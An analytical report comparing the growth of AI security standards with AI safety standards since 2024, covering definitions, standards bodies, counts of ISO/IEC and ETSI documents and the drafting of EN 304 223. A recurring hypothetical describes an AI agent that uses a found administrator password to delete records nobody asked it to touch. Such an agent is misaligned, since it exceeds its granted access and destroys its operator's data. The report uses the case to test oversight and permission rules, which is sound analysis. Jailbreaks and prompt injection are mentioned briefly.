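# The rise of AI cybersecurity standards relative to AI safety standards since 2024

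## What separates a security standard from a safety standard

A technical standard is a published document that sets out how to make, test or run something, so that buyers, suppliers and regulators can work from the same text. Since 2024, governments, standards bodies and industry groups have published several standards for protecting artificial intelligence (AI) systems from attackers, including a British code of practice in January 2025, the European Standard ETSI EN 304 223 in December 2025 and the international standard ISO/IEC 27090 in October 2026. Other standards address harm that AI systems cause without an attacker's involvement. Observers disagree about whether the growth of security standards takes resources from this safety work or helps it, partly because they use the words "security" and "safety" differently.

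An AI security standard is one whose main purpose is to protect AI systems, their data and their users from deliberate attack. An AI safety standard is one whose main purpose is to prevent harm from an AI system's own behaviour or use, whether or not anyone attacks it. Both definitions refer to the main purpose because a single document often contains both security and safety provisions.

### Two places to draw the line

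*AI Safety vs. AI Security*, a 2025 paper by Lin, Sun and Shroff of Ohio State University, distinguishes the two by intent. It defines a secure AI system as one that withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, preserving its confidentiality (outsiders cannot read protected information), integrity (they cannot alter it) and availability (they cannot disable the system). So every security problem involves an asset worth protecting, an adversary who targets it and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. A safe system avoids causing unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals or training data are uncertain. Safety therefore covers bias, malfunction and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.

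They illustrate the difference with a message $m$ that Alice sends Bob over a noisy line. She attaches a checksum, $S = \mathrm{CRC}(m)$, a short number computed from the text. Bob computes the same number from what he receives, and if the two differ, he knows that noise has corrupted the message. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that also depends on a secret key $k$, $S = \mathrm{MAC}(m, k)$, which Eve cannot forge. The message changes in both cases, but the remedy depends on whether somebody meant to change it.

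An earlier paper, *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), instead distinguishes the two by what is being protected. Safety work protects the outside world from the system, while security work protects the system from outsiders. Qi and colleagues point out that older industries keep the two apart. Nuclear negotiators, for instance, handled accidents and malicious acts in separate treaties, and the two communities developed separate laws and habits of sharing information. The paper also explains why the methods differ. Accidents are fairly stable over time, so an engineer with enough data can estimate how often they happen. Attackers adapt, and they can make a fault that would occur by chance once in a million uses happen every time. A safety standard can thus reasonably require a measured failure rate, whereas a security standard has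 to address the weakest point.

Classifying a problem by intent usually gives the same result as classifying it by what needs protecting, but the results differ when a legitimate user misuses a system. Suppose a paying customer logs in to a chatbot with his own password, asks for working malware and gets it. His malicious intent makes this a security matter under the first test, but it is a safety matter under the second, because he has stolen nothing from the system and altered nothing in it, and the harm will fall on strangers. Lin and colleagues place misuse where the two fields overlap and then try to divide it. They class a user's reliance on false medical advice as a safety failure, and an attacker's use of prompt injection (text that overrides a model's instructions) to get past its filters as a security failure. The customer who gets malware just by asking fits neither description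 well. Lin and colleagues also note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, a survey of the science that the British government supported, counts malicious use under safety.

A related dispute concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's refusals. Critics say the bomb-making instructions a jailbroken chatbot gives are too crude to hurt anyone. Qi and colleagues reply that, from a security point of view, the guardrail is part of the system, so its failure matters regardless of how useful the answer was. They concede a grey area, since casual users also give systems hostile input out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. This makes it hard to base a standard on intent, because the standard addresses the developer, who often cannot know what the user meant to do.

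### Four cases

If an attacker adds falsified records to the training data for a hospital's diagnostic model and the model starts to misread scans, that is a security failure on either test, because someone intended it and the system's integrity was compromised first. The harm patients suffer afterwards is a safety matter. *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, the UK government's 2024 consultation on its draft code, makes the general point that cyber security is "an essential precondition" for safe AI.

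Model theft is a simpler case. The thief breaches confidentiality and the owner loses something valuable, but nobody else is necessarily harmed. The theft is a security failure whether or not the thief later removes the model's guardrails and does damage with the copy.

A biased hiring tool can cause harm without an adversary. Software that learned from a firm's past decisions might rank women below equally qualified men. If its data were intact and its servers were running, it could still pass a security audit on every point. Lin and colleagues class bias as a safety problem and give the similar example of a medical system that resists data breaches but is unsafe because of its built-in biases. If thousands of employers bought the same hiring tool, it would cause societal-scale harm, meaning harm spread across a population or its institutions.

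The distinction is hard to apply to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in several steps by operating other software. Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records. The agent encounters a locked database, finds an administrator's password in an old file, logs in with it and deletes records that nobody asked it to touch. Judged by its cause, this is a safety failure, because no attacker tampered with the agent or tricked it.

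Yet security engineers deal with this kind of damage, unauthorized access and lost data, every day, and they already know the remedy. Provision 2.5 of the British draft code requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions its function needs and to assess the risk of those permissions. As worded, it applies whether or not there is an attacker. Following it would have made the agent's overreach harder, even though the UK government explicitly left wider safety issues outside the code's scope.

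Whether the agent's conduct counts as a security failure in its own right depends on the definition. It does not under Lin and colleagues' definition, which requires an intentional attack. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) excludes it more explicitly, because it defines security as stopping malicious actors "other than the model itself" and puts harm from the model's own failings under safety. Older usage was broader. *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) traces the term "cyber security" to a 1991 report, *Computers at Risk*, which defined security as protection against unwanted disclosure, modification or destruction of data. That definition covers unwanted deletion regardless of who or what caused it, and early writers on the subject did worry about computers that create danger through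 their own unpredictability.

The agent fits safety standards because of where the harm began, and it also fits security standards because of what the agent broke and what would have stopped it. This overlap is limited, because permission controls help only when the harm depends on access that can be blocked. The hiring tool does all its damage with the access it is supposed to have, and so would an agent that sent customers false information from an email account it was supposed to use.

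### Who writes standards, and what force they have

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write information-technology standards through a joint committee. One of its subcommittees handles information security and another handles AI, so largely different experts work on the two subjects. The voting members are national bodies, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

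EU law recognises three European standards organisations, as ETSI's *The Standards Ecosystem* (2023) explains: CEN for most industries, CENELEC for electrical technology and ETSI, which began in telecommunications. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees, according to ANSI's *About the European Standards Organizations* (2013). ETSI also admits companies directly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, publishes voluntary frameworks that firms and other governments often borrow. Its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 lists safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI.

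None of these bodies can force anyone to follow its standards. The EU's regulation on standardisation (EUR-Lex, 2024) defines a standard as a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". Within a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, but a firm has to meet the requirements only if it wants to claim that it follows the standard, or if a contract or law obliges it to.

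Documents still differ considerably in authority, mainly because of who must approve them before publication. At ETSI, the responsible technical committee can adopt a technical specification alone. For a European Standard, national standards organisations must also hold a public enquiry and then cast a weighted national vote, according to ETSI's *standards making*.

| Document | Who adopts it | Force |
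|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Usually a government or an industry body | Voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to it |
| Technical specification | At ETSI, the technical committee | Voluntary; relatively quick to issue |
| International standard | National members of ISO and IEC, by vote | Voluntary; each country decides whether to adopt it |
| European Standard (EN) | National standards bodies, by vote | Voluntary for firms; national bodies must withdraw conflicting standards |
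| Harmonised standard | The same bodies, at the European Commission's request | Voluntary, but gives a presumption of conformity once the EU cites it |
| Law | A legislature | Compulsory, with penalties |

The harmonised standard differs from the others in that it can acquire much of the practical force of law while remaining voluntary. An EU product law usually states its "essential requirements" in broad terms, and a harmonised standard supplies the technical detail. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may prove compliance another way, but this usually takes more work. A simple count of published standards does not show this legal effect, and it also omits de facto standards, which are specifications that become the norm through use without any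 formal body adopting them.

### Securitization and the two theses

Governments may push security standards harder than safety standards because of how the word "security" frames an issue. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, known as the Copenhagen School, defines securitization as presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies priority and exceptional measures.

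Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) cites the book in describing four parts of the process. A speaker with authority, such as a minister, declares that something faces a threat to its existence. The threatened thing, or "referent object", is often the state, but it can be an economy or a climate. An audience then has to accept the claim, and until it does, the declaration is only a "securitizing move". Once the audience accepts it, the speaker can take measures that ordinary rules would forbid. Governments securitized terrorism after September 2001, with mass surveillance among the results, even though traffic accidents kill far more people each year.

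Securitization theory fits AI standards only loosely. *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) argues that the theory leaves unclear which audience counts and when it has been persuaded. That criticism is fair here, because a minister may speak to voters while national standards bodies do the voting. Standards are also adopted through a public enquiry and a weighted vote, a process very different from the emergency measures the theory describes. A milder idea from Hansen and Nissenbaum seems to fit better. They observe that the security label gives a problem a status and priority that other problems lack. They also describe "technification", in which an issue comes to look like a neutral matter for experts and drops out of political argument.

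The meaning of "safety" also varies by jurisdiction. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which words cluster around "safety" in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. The closest word was "health" in the EU, "robustness" in the United States and "stability" in China, where one word, *anquan* (安全), covers both safety and security. Their method measures the language of policy documents, which may differ from what regulators enforce.

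Scholars also disagree about whether securitization is good. The Copenhagen School generally prefers to keep issues in normal politics, while some critics answer that a danger as serious as climate change needs the security label to attract resources. The argument over AI standards includes a similar disagreement.

The crowding-out thesis is that security work takes attention, people and legal force that would otherwise have gone to safety standards. On this view, data poisoning and model theft get detailed requirements, while requirements for bias in hiring tools are delayed.

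According to the vehicle thesis, security standards bring safety requirements into force where standards labelled "safety" would stall. On this view, governments accept a rule about permissions because it keeps out hackers, and the same rule also restrains an AI agent that oversteps when no hacker is involved.

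## How much each kind of standard has grown since 2024

The crowding-out thesis and the vehicle thesis both assume that security standards have grown faster than safety standards. The large public catalogues of AI standards don't show whether this is true. ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*, which the United Nations telecommunications agency leads, gives access to more than 870 published or pending documents, but ITU sorts them by industry and by the human activity that the AI system automates. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that Canada's database of AI and data standards has 420 relevant entries and Britain's AI Standards Hub has more than 500. The Hub tags its entries by topic, such as bias, explainability and privacy, so in principle somebody could separate the security standards from the safety standards, but all three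 totals count them together.

Recommendations far outnumber the documents that contain them. *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy et al., 2025) condensed over 7,000 recommended practices from 52 reports into one framework. The reports averaged about 135 practices each, though one extra document can add a great deal of advice or hardly any.

In early 2026, ASCET, a programme that NIST and the standards body ASTM International set up to support American work on standards, surveyed AI standards for gaps. According to ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026), it found standards lacking, insufficient or fragmented on bias, the origin and history of data, and how people interpret and respond to AI outputs. Bias and human interaction with AI are mostly safety subjects, while data history matters to both safety and cybersecurity. The survey is some evidence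 that safety standards are behind where they should be, but it doesn't measure how fast either kind has grown.

### A coding rule and a small count

A workable rule is to classify each document by its published scope statement, or by its title if that statement is unavailable. A document counts as security or safety, as defined earlier, according to its main purpose, and as both if the two purposes have similar weight. Documents on terminology, data quality, computing methods, accuracy scores, certification procedure or environmental cost count as neither.

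Documents on testing, transparency, explainability, logging, robustness and general quality are hard to classify. They help engineers find faulty behaviour, but preventing harm isn't their stated purpose. Under a strict definition, they are neither safety nor cybersecurity standards, but under a broad one they count as safety standards, so the safety figures below are ranges.

SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee for AI, has the most complete public record. In December 2020 ISO listed 6 published SC 42 documents and 22 under development. *Overview of the AI Standards Program and Novel Ecosystem Approach*, by the subcommittee's chair, Diab (2024), reports 25 published documents and 35 active projects by February 2024. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) lists 32 published and 44 active that September. iTeh, an online standards shop, listed 45 published documents on its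 page *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* in April 2026 and 46 by June. The shop and the subcommittee may count slightly differently, because adding the ten documents that iTeh lists as published after September 2024 to the subcommittee's 32 gives 42, not 45.

| Documents | Security | Safety | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42, published January 2024 to April 2026 (20) | 0 | 4–8 | 0 | 12–16 |
| SC 42, projects added in the year to September 2024 (23) | 0 | 5–10 | 0 | 13–18 |
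| ETSI's Securing AI committee and ISO/IEC's SC 27, selected documents since 2024 (5) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| NIST's contributions to ISO/IEC projects, March 2026 (15) | 1 | 2–4 | 1 | 9–11 |

The rows overlap, so the columns should not be added up.

Of SC 42's 20 recent publications, four meet the strict test for safety. They cover functional safety (TR 5469), the controllability of automated systems (TS 8200), unwanted bias (TS 12791) and the assessment of a system's impact on people and societies (ISO/IEC 42005). The broad test also includes documents on quality evaluation, transparency, explainability and testing. Of the 23 new projects, those on human oversight and on societal and ethical concerns meet the strict test, as do three parts of a functional safety series. The broad test also includes projects on logging, robustness, uncertainty, a revised quality model and "AI-enhanced nudging".

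The zeros under security arise because SC 42 leaves security to SC 27, the ISO/IEC subcommittee for information security, and keeps in touch with it through a liaison group. SC 27 contributes ISO/IEC 27090 to the table. ETSI's Securing AI committee contributes the technical specification TS 104 223, the European Standard EN 304 223 that followed it, and TS 104 033 on AI computing platforms. All four count as security. The document coded "both" is TR 104 159, a report on generative AI that ETSI was still preparing when EN 304 223 came out. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* lists the report's subjects as deepfakes, misinformation, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright.

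NIST needs separate treatment because it mostly publishes guidelines. *The International AI Standards Landscape* (NIST, 2026) reserves the word "standard" for a document that a recognized body approves by consensus, so a count of standards excludes NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework. The list of ISO/IEC projects to which NIST contributes can still be coded. Of its 15 entries, 14 belong to SC 42 and one, ISO/IEC 27090, belongs to SC 27.

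The table has no separate row for JTC 21, the AI committee of CEN and CENELEC. BSI runs a British committee that follows both SC 42 and JTC 21, and BSI's *ART/1* listed 110 items in progress in June 2026 for the two combined, including national projects. SC 42 and JTC 21 also develop some texts in parallel, including two on natural language processing, so adding their totals would count some projects twice.

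Even this small count can support quite different headlines. Take security documents as a share of all those with a clear main purpose, leaving out "both" and "neither". With four security documents and the strict four for safety, the share is

$$\frac{4}{4+4} = 50\%.$$

But EN 304 223 builds on TS 104 223 and covers the same ground. Treating the pair as one text and using the broad safety figure gives

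$$\frac{3}{3+8} \approx 27\%.$$

The security share has fallen by almost half, although the documents haven't changed. The true share could be above 50%, because the four security documents are only a selection of the committees' output. A smaller bias overstates the security share, because the SC 42 tally ends in April 2026 and ISO/IEC 27090 appeared in October.

Neither percentage measures growth since the start of 2024. According to the European Commission, ETSI set up its industry group on securing AI in October 2019, so work on AI security standards had begun before 2024. Measuring a trend would require all of that group's past publications.

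### Safety work at ISO and IEC

Functional safety is the most established safety subject at SC 42. It is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as a sensor that stops a factory press when a hand gets too close. TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers AI inside such a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design safety functions. It is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements.

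Its successor, the three-part series TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements as well as guidance and examples. SC 42 agreed in April 2023 to hold a ballot on the project, which it is developing with the IEC subcommittee responsible for industrial control systems. In June 2026, 38 months after that decision, BSI still listed TS 22440 as unfinished and at the proposal stage. The listed stage is probably out of date, since Diab had reported a working draft in February 2024.

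This series is important for robots and machinery, but less useful for a chatbot that misleads people or an agent that exceeds its instructions. TS 8200 is more relevant to those cases because it covers how to observe a system's state, transfer control and handle uncertainty during the transfer, but none of the 20 scope statements refers to misalignment. The impact assessment standard is relevant to societal-scale harm. The nudging project could be relevant to mass manipulation, although its title doesn't show whether it will restrict nudging.

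Standards bodies have continued to start new safety work. BSI lists June 2026 as the start of drafting for guidance on generative AI risks and schedules a document on reliability for October. NIST is editing a common data format for reports of AI incidents. A count limited to SC 42, the AI subcommittee, would miss some safety projects. In February 2026, ISO (2026) listed two proposals on safety and AI in road vehicles, both from its vehicle committee.

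### How the answer changes with the measure

Within SC 42, safety documents make up the same share of publications by page count as by number of documents. The 20 publications total 846 pages in English. The four safety documents under the strict definition have 170 pages (20%), and the eight under the broad definition have 338 (40%). The match is mostly coincidence, because one collection of use cases takes up 169 pages. Without it, the safety shares by page count would be 25% and 50%.

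Security standards are more likely than safety standards to set requirements. None of the four strict safety documents mentions requirements in its scope statement. TR 5469 is a report, the documents on bias and controllability are technical specifications that set out techniques and a framework, and ISO/IEC 42005 is a full standard that offers guidance. Only three of SC 42's 20 scope statements mention requirements, and those concern testing, certification bodies and the management of data quality. By contrast, EN 304 223 sets requirements under 13 principles. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that TS 104 033 covers operational details such as prohibiting remote access to root-level accounts, which have full control of a machine. A proper comparison would count the requirements in the full text of every document, but the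 difference in kind is fairly clear.

Security standards also appear to have been developed faster. Meeting records from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) show that SC 42 approved its functional safety report in April 2020, and the report was published 45 months later. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, took 38 months, from October 2020 to December 2023. TS 8200 took about 36 months from the decision to hold a ballot. The security standard EN 304 223 took at most 23 months from the British consultation of 2024 to its completion in December 2025 (IDM dates its publication to 15 January 2026).

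But ETSI started from an existing British text and followed its own procedure, so the comparison may reflect differences between the organisations more than differences between their subjects. ISO/IEC 27090 would make a fairer comparison, because it went through the same kind of international process as the SC 42 documents. Counting from committee approval also makes a project look a year faster than it was if it spent a year in informal discussion first.

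A single citation in law could give a document more force than all of these. IDM gives an example from outside AI. Australian rules that took effect in March 2026 require makers of smart devices to meet security standards based on ETSI EN 303 645, which covers consumer products. ETSI also publishes EN 304 223, which has the same formal status, so legislatures could plausibly cite it too, though this doesn't show that any will.

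Measuring growth by adoption would probably favour documents that cover both safety and security. Organisations can seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, and SC 42 has since published requirements for the bodies that certify them, so counting certificates would measure use directly. NIST notes that some people regard ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion standards as SC 42's flagship products. NIST also reports that other standards refer explicitly to its own risk framework, which the table leaves out.

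### Splitting, mixing and misleading titles

Security committees tend to divide a subject into several documents, each of which adds one to the security total. ETSI produced a security framework for AI computing platforms and then wrote TS 104 033 to turn it into requirements. It also issued TS 104 223 and later published much the same material as a European Standard.

SC 42 also splits standards into parts. Its functional safety series has three parts and its data quality series has six. If the three functional safety parts count as one project, SC 42's new safety projects fall from 5–10 out of 23 to 3–8 out of 21. A count that merges the split ETSI documents should merge SC 42's too.

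Management standards pose a different classification problem. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to manage the risks of its AI systems, including both attacks and harmful behaviour. Its scope statement refers to developing and using AI "responsibly" but doesn't contain the words "safety" or "security". A coder would put the standard under neither category based on that statement alone, but under both after reading the whole document. It was published in December 2023, a month too early for the table, so its classification doesn't affect the figures above.

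Committee names are also an unreliable guide to whether a standard is about security. The European Commission gives three aims for ETSI's original Securing AI group: using AI to improve security, defending against attacks that use AI, and protecting AI itself. Only work on the third meets the definition of an AI security standard. ETSI's neutrally named DATA committee has written a report that deals partly with fairness. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) describes how the report's developers tried its metrics on American census data. About 31% of the men in the dataset were marked as high earners, against about 11% of the women, and the report treats a gap that large as a warning of bias. A coder who assumed that all of ETSI's AI work was about security would misclassify the report, and one who relied on its title would probably classify it as neither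 security nor safety.

A withdrawal also doesn't necessarily mean that safety work was scrapped. BSI's page listed 12 withdrawn documents in June 2026, including the British editions of ISO/IEC 42001 and of a report on bias. Those two editions were more likely replaced by ones adopted at European level than scrapped, because iTeh still listed both originals in SC 42's catalogue in April.

### Why growth in security is not evidence of displacement

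Security's share of standards can rise even while the number of safety standards grows. Suppose a field starts with two security standards and eight safety standards, and later has six and twelve. Security's share has risen from 20% to 33%, although the number of safety standards has grown by half. The crowding-out thesis is the stronger claim that there would have been more than twelve safety standards without the security work, which can't be tested by counting finished documents.

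SC 42 has published faster since February 2024. It added 19 publications in the 38 months to that date, or one every two months. Over the next 26 months it added at least 17, based on the lower total of 42, or about two every three months. Most of these were neither safety nor security documents, so the figures reflect a productive AI subcommittee more than a surge in safety work.

Publications also reflect changes late. SC 42's documents often take three to four years, so most of what it published in 2024 and 2025 dates from decisions made between 2020 and 2022. If governments or companies began moving people from safety to security in 2025, the effect on published standards might not show until 2028 or later. New project approvals would show the shift sooner, and the safety projects that started in 2026 are modest evidence against the idea that safety work has largely stopped.

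Any lead that security standards have may instead reflect that engineers already know more about what to write in them. After consulting stakeholders, NIST sorted possible AI standards by how ready the science is. It put security and privacy, along with terminology and testing methods, among the subjects that are urgently needed and ready to standardise. It judged that interpretability and explainability still need significant foundational work. If this explanation is right, moving security experts to safety committees would not necessarily speed up the work there. The explanation has limits, since SC 42 has already published a specification on explainability.

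Evidence that security work displaced safety work would have to come from inside the committees, for example from experts who left SC 42 for security groups, safety projects that lapsed because they had no editor, or funders who moved their money. SC 42's business plan of September 2024 mentions a shortage of capacity, including difficulty training new editors and maintaining quality. It attributes these difficulties to the growth of SC 42's own programme and does not mention competition from security work. The plan predates the British code and the ETSI standards, so such competition may have begun later.

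## The UK code of practice and the ETSI standard built on it

The security standard EN 304 223 began as a British government text, and much of its drafting record is public. The government published its draft, a summary of the comments it received and an explanation of its edits. The record shows what happened to the safety proposals submitted, and how much of the final text would restrain an AI system that misbehaves when no one has attacked it.

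### From guidelines to European Standard

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023, and agencies from 18 countries endorsed them. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then used the guidelines to write a draft code of practice with numbered provisions. The UK government explained in its call for views that the draft used "shall" and "should" the way standards bodies do because DSIT planned to submit the text to one.

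| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC and CISA guidelines | November 2023 | |
| Call for views opens | 15 May 2024 | About 6 months |
| Voluntary code of practice | 31 January 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Technical specification TS 104 223 | 23 April 2025 (announced) | Under 3 months |
| European Standard EN 304 223 | 8 December 2025 (adopted) | 7.5 months |

The whole process took about 25 months, or just under 19 from the opening of the consultation. According to DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025), DSIT chose ETSI partly because industry has a key role there, its standards are free and its process is usually fast. Some respondents had wanted the government to concentrate on work in other standards bodies, and some saw no need for a new standard. ETSI did move quickly, announcing the technical specification less than 12 weeks after the code appeared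 (ETSI, 2025).

ETSI probably moved quickly because it changed little in DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The first nine principles, which contain 57 of the European Standard's 72 provisions, follow the code's wording almost exactly, with differences mostly in numbering, spelling and cross-references. ETSI also added notes that relate the standard's roles to those in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. National standards bodies voted on the text in late 2025, but DSIT had made most of the choices that matter for safety by January of that year.

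### Where the UK drew the line

The call for views stated at the outset that the draft covered cyber security risks to AI and did not address "wider issues such as safety or the cyber security risks that stem from AI".

The draft's exclusion of risks that stem from AI is broader than it seems. It clearly applies to a criminal who uses a chatbot to write malware. On a plain reading, it also applies to an AI agent that breaks into another company's network on its own initiative. The other company would certainly call that a cyber security problem, but the draft was meant to protect the agent.

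DSIT's main reason for the limit was that other parts of government already had the excluded subjects in hand. Its response to the consultation lists them:

- The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit worked on bias, and its grant competition had awarded more than £465,000.
- The Online Safety Act covered illegal AI-generated content, and content harmful to children, on the services it regulates.
- The AI Safety Institute tested advanced models, and its research covered their capacity to act autonomously and evade human oversight.
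- The government had promised binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

In its 2024 call for views, the British government also argued that existing work on AI standards paid too little attention to baseline security, which fits the lack of security documents in SC 42's catalogue. The code came out of a cyber security programme whose method had worked before. In 2018 the UK published a voluntary code for internet-connected consumer devices, and it later based compulsory requirements on that work.

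This is a sensible way to divide a ministry's work, but it left AI safety without an equivalent to the code. None of the four programmes was a technical standard. The Safety Institute's plan to develop best practices that other countries could adopt came closest.

### What the consultation showed

DSIT received 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Of the 116 respondents who answered the main question, 80% agreed with the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, 11% disagreed and 9% didn't know. Support for including each of the draft's 12 principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

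These figures show strong support for a security code, but no survey question covered whether the code should leave out safety. The closest question was whether any principles or provisions were missing, and half of the 100 people who answered it said yes. DSIT reports that a "significant amount" of what they suggested concerned ethics, bias, safety and other subjects outside the code's scope, and DSIT took none of it forward. Probably only a small number of people made these suggestions, since DSIT lists requests for requirements on ethics, and on topics other than security, among the themes that fewer than 15% of respondents raised.

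The government excluded safety content from a security standard and recorded its reason, but this gives the crowding-out thesis only limited support. If DSIT had never proposed a security code, these respondents would have had no consultation to send their suggestions to. DSIT also mentioned no transfer of staff or money from safety work to the code in its response. The thesis would be stronger if the four other programmes had lost support because of the code.

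### How DSIT's edits affected safety

The text became more demanding overall. Of the draft's 73 provisions, 43 (59%) contained a "shall", compared with 49 of the 72 (68%) in EN 304 223.

Several edits weakened provisions on an AI system's own behaviour. Provision 4.1 of the draft required developers and operators to put effective non-AI safeguards around a model's outputs. Some respondents found this burdensome and others misread its purpose, so DSIT replaced the requirement with a recommendation to make human oversight possible.

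Provision 9.2 of the draft required developers to confirm through testing that their models performed as intended. The draft also recommended red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. DSIT removed both after respondents called this group of provisions too prescriptive, noting that no agreed international framework for red teaming existed. The new version requires operators to test a system before deployment but doesn't specify what the tests must show.

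Smaller edits narrowed the text in the same direction. One provision now refers to controls for the "security", rather than the "safety", of data. DSIT also clarified that the new testing it recommends after a major update should focus on security. The draft had quoted a suggestion from the 2023 guidelines that developers consider the effects on wider society if an AI component "behaves unexpectedly", but the threat modelling provision in EN 304 223 mentions only attacks.

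DSIT strengthened other provisions that are useful for safety. It turned two recommendations into requirements, so operators must now log what the system and its users do and must tell users about the system's limitations and likely failures. At the suggestion of a few respondents, it also added a requirement that systems withstand "AI system failure" as well as attacks.

On balance, the losses seem more important. Provisions 4.1 and 9.2 of the draft dealt directly with what a model does, and nothing in the final standard requires a developer to show that a model behaves as intended.

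### What the standard contains

EN 304 223, published as ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), covers an AI system from design to disposal. Its 13 principles are grouped into five phases, and each principle has 2 to 9 provisions. In the table, "shall" covers every provision that contains a requirement, including the four that also contain a recommendation.

| Phase | Principles | "Shall" | "Should" only |
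|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Threats and risk management; 4. Human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5. Assets; 6. Infrastructure; 7. Supply chain; 8. Documentation; 9. Testing and evaluation | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communication with end-users and affected entities | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Updates; 12. Monitoring behaviour | 3 | 5 |
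| Secure end of life | 13. Disposal of data and models | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 49 | 23 |

Most of the duties fall on developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and on system operators, who deploy and maintain it. Data custodians, who control data access and integrity, have fewer. One company can hold all three roles. End-users mainly receive information and protection, but the standard also requires them to help protect sensitive data.

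The recommendations cluster in the principles that deal with behaviour. Only 4 of the 15 provisions on human responsibility, testing and monitoring contain a requirement, compared with 45 of the 57 provisions (79%) in the other ten principles. Some of the testing recommendations cover security details, such as using independent security testers, which partly explains the difference. In the draft, the same three principles had 6 requirements among 17 provisions, and one of those 6 moved to the principle on infrastructure. These principles therefore already had the lowest share of requirements before DSIT edited the text.

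### Testing the text against misbehaviour without an attacker

The earlier example, in which an agent found an administrator's password in an old file and deleted customer records, shows which provisions apply to a system's own conduct. The call for views excluded safety, but the scope clause of EN 304 223 doesn't repeat that exclusion, so an assessor has to decide from the wording of each provision whether it covers safety.

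| Provision | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2 | Withstanding attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure | Required |
| 5.1.2-6 | Limiting permissions on other systems | Required |
| 5.1.4-1 | Making human oversight possible | Recommended |
| 5.1.4-3 | Technical measures that make oversight effective | Required only where oversight is a risk control |
| 5.4.2-1 | Logging system and user actions | Required |
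| 5.4.2-2 | Analysing the logs for undesired or unexpected behaviour | Recommended |
| 5.4.2-3 | Monitoring the system's internal states | Recommended |
| 5.4.2-4 | Monitoring performance over time | Recommended |

The permissions rule (provision 2.5 in the draft, now 5.1.2-6) is the most useful here because an agent that could reach the customer database but not the old files would not have found the password.

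But the final rule is narrower than the British draft. The draft limited the permissions "used by" the AI system, whereas EN 304 223 limits those "granted to" it. The agent took an administrator's rights that nobody had granted it. A company could therefore argue that it met the provision because it had granted the correct permissions, even though its agent went on to use others. The draft also explained that the rule meant restricting the identities a system uses and adding fail-safes outside the AI where necessary. The standard omits both points. DSIT described the new wording as a clarification of scope, so the narrowing may well be accidental.

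Provision 5.1.2-2 could in principle require much more. It lists "AI system failure" separately from attacks, so it must cover some faults that no attacker causes. But the standard doesn't define failure. An engineer might take the word to mean a crash or an outage, in which case the agent didn't fail, because it kept running and finished its job. Someone else might say that deleting the wrong records is a failure. The verb "withstand" favours the engineer's reading, since it suggests a system that keeps working when something goes wrong. A court or an assessor could reasonably adopt either reading.

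The two provisions on human oversight stop companies from claiming oversight that doesn't exist, but they don't oblige anyone to provide it. Provision 5.1.4-1 recommends that developers or operators build in the means for oversight. Provision 5.1.4-3 requires effective technical measures, but only "where human oversight is a risk control", meaning that the company relies on a person to reduce a risk. If the company had told its customers that an employee approved every deletion, it would have had to make that approval work, but the requirement would not have applied if it had decided to let the agent run unsupervised.

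Monitoring has a similar gap. Operators must log what the system does, but the standard only recommends that they read the log. That recommendation, 5.4.2-2, is the provision closest to safety work because it includes checking that models "continue to produce desired outputs". It also gives data drift, a gradual change in the data a system receives, as a possible cause of unexpected behaviour, and drift can happen without an attack.

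The provisions on internal states and on performance are more closely tied to security. Internal states, the computations inside a model, could matter for misalignment because a system with unintended aims might still give acceptable answers for a long time. The standard recommends monitoring them only where this would help with security threats or future security analysis. It recommends tracking performance to detect changes "that could affect security".

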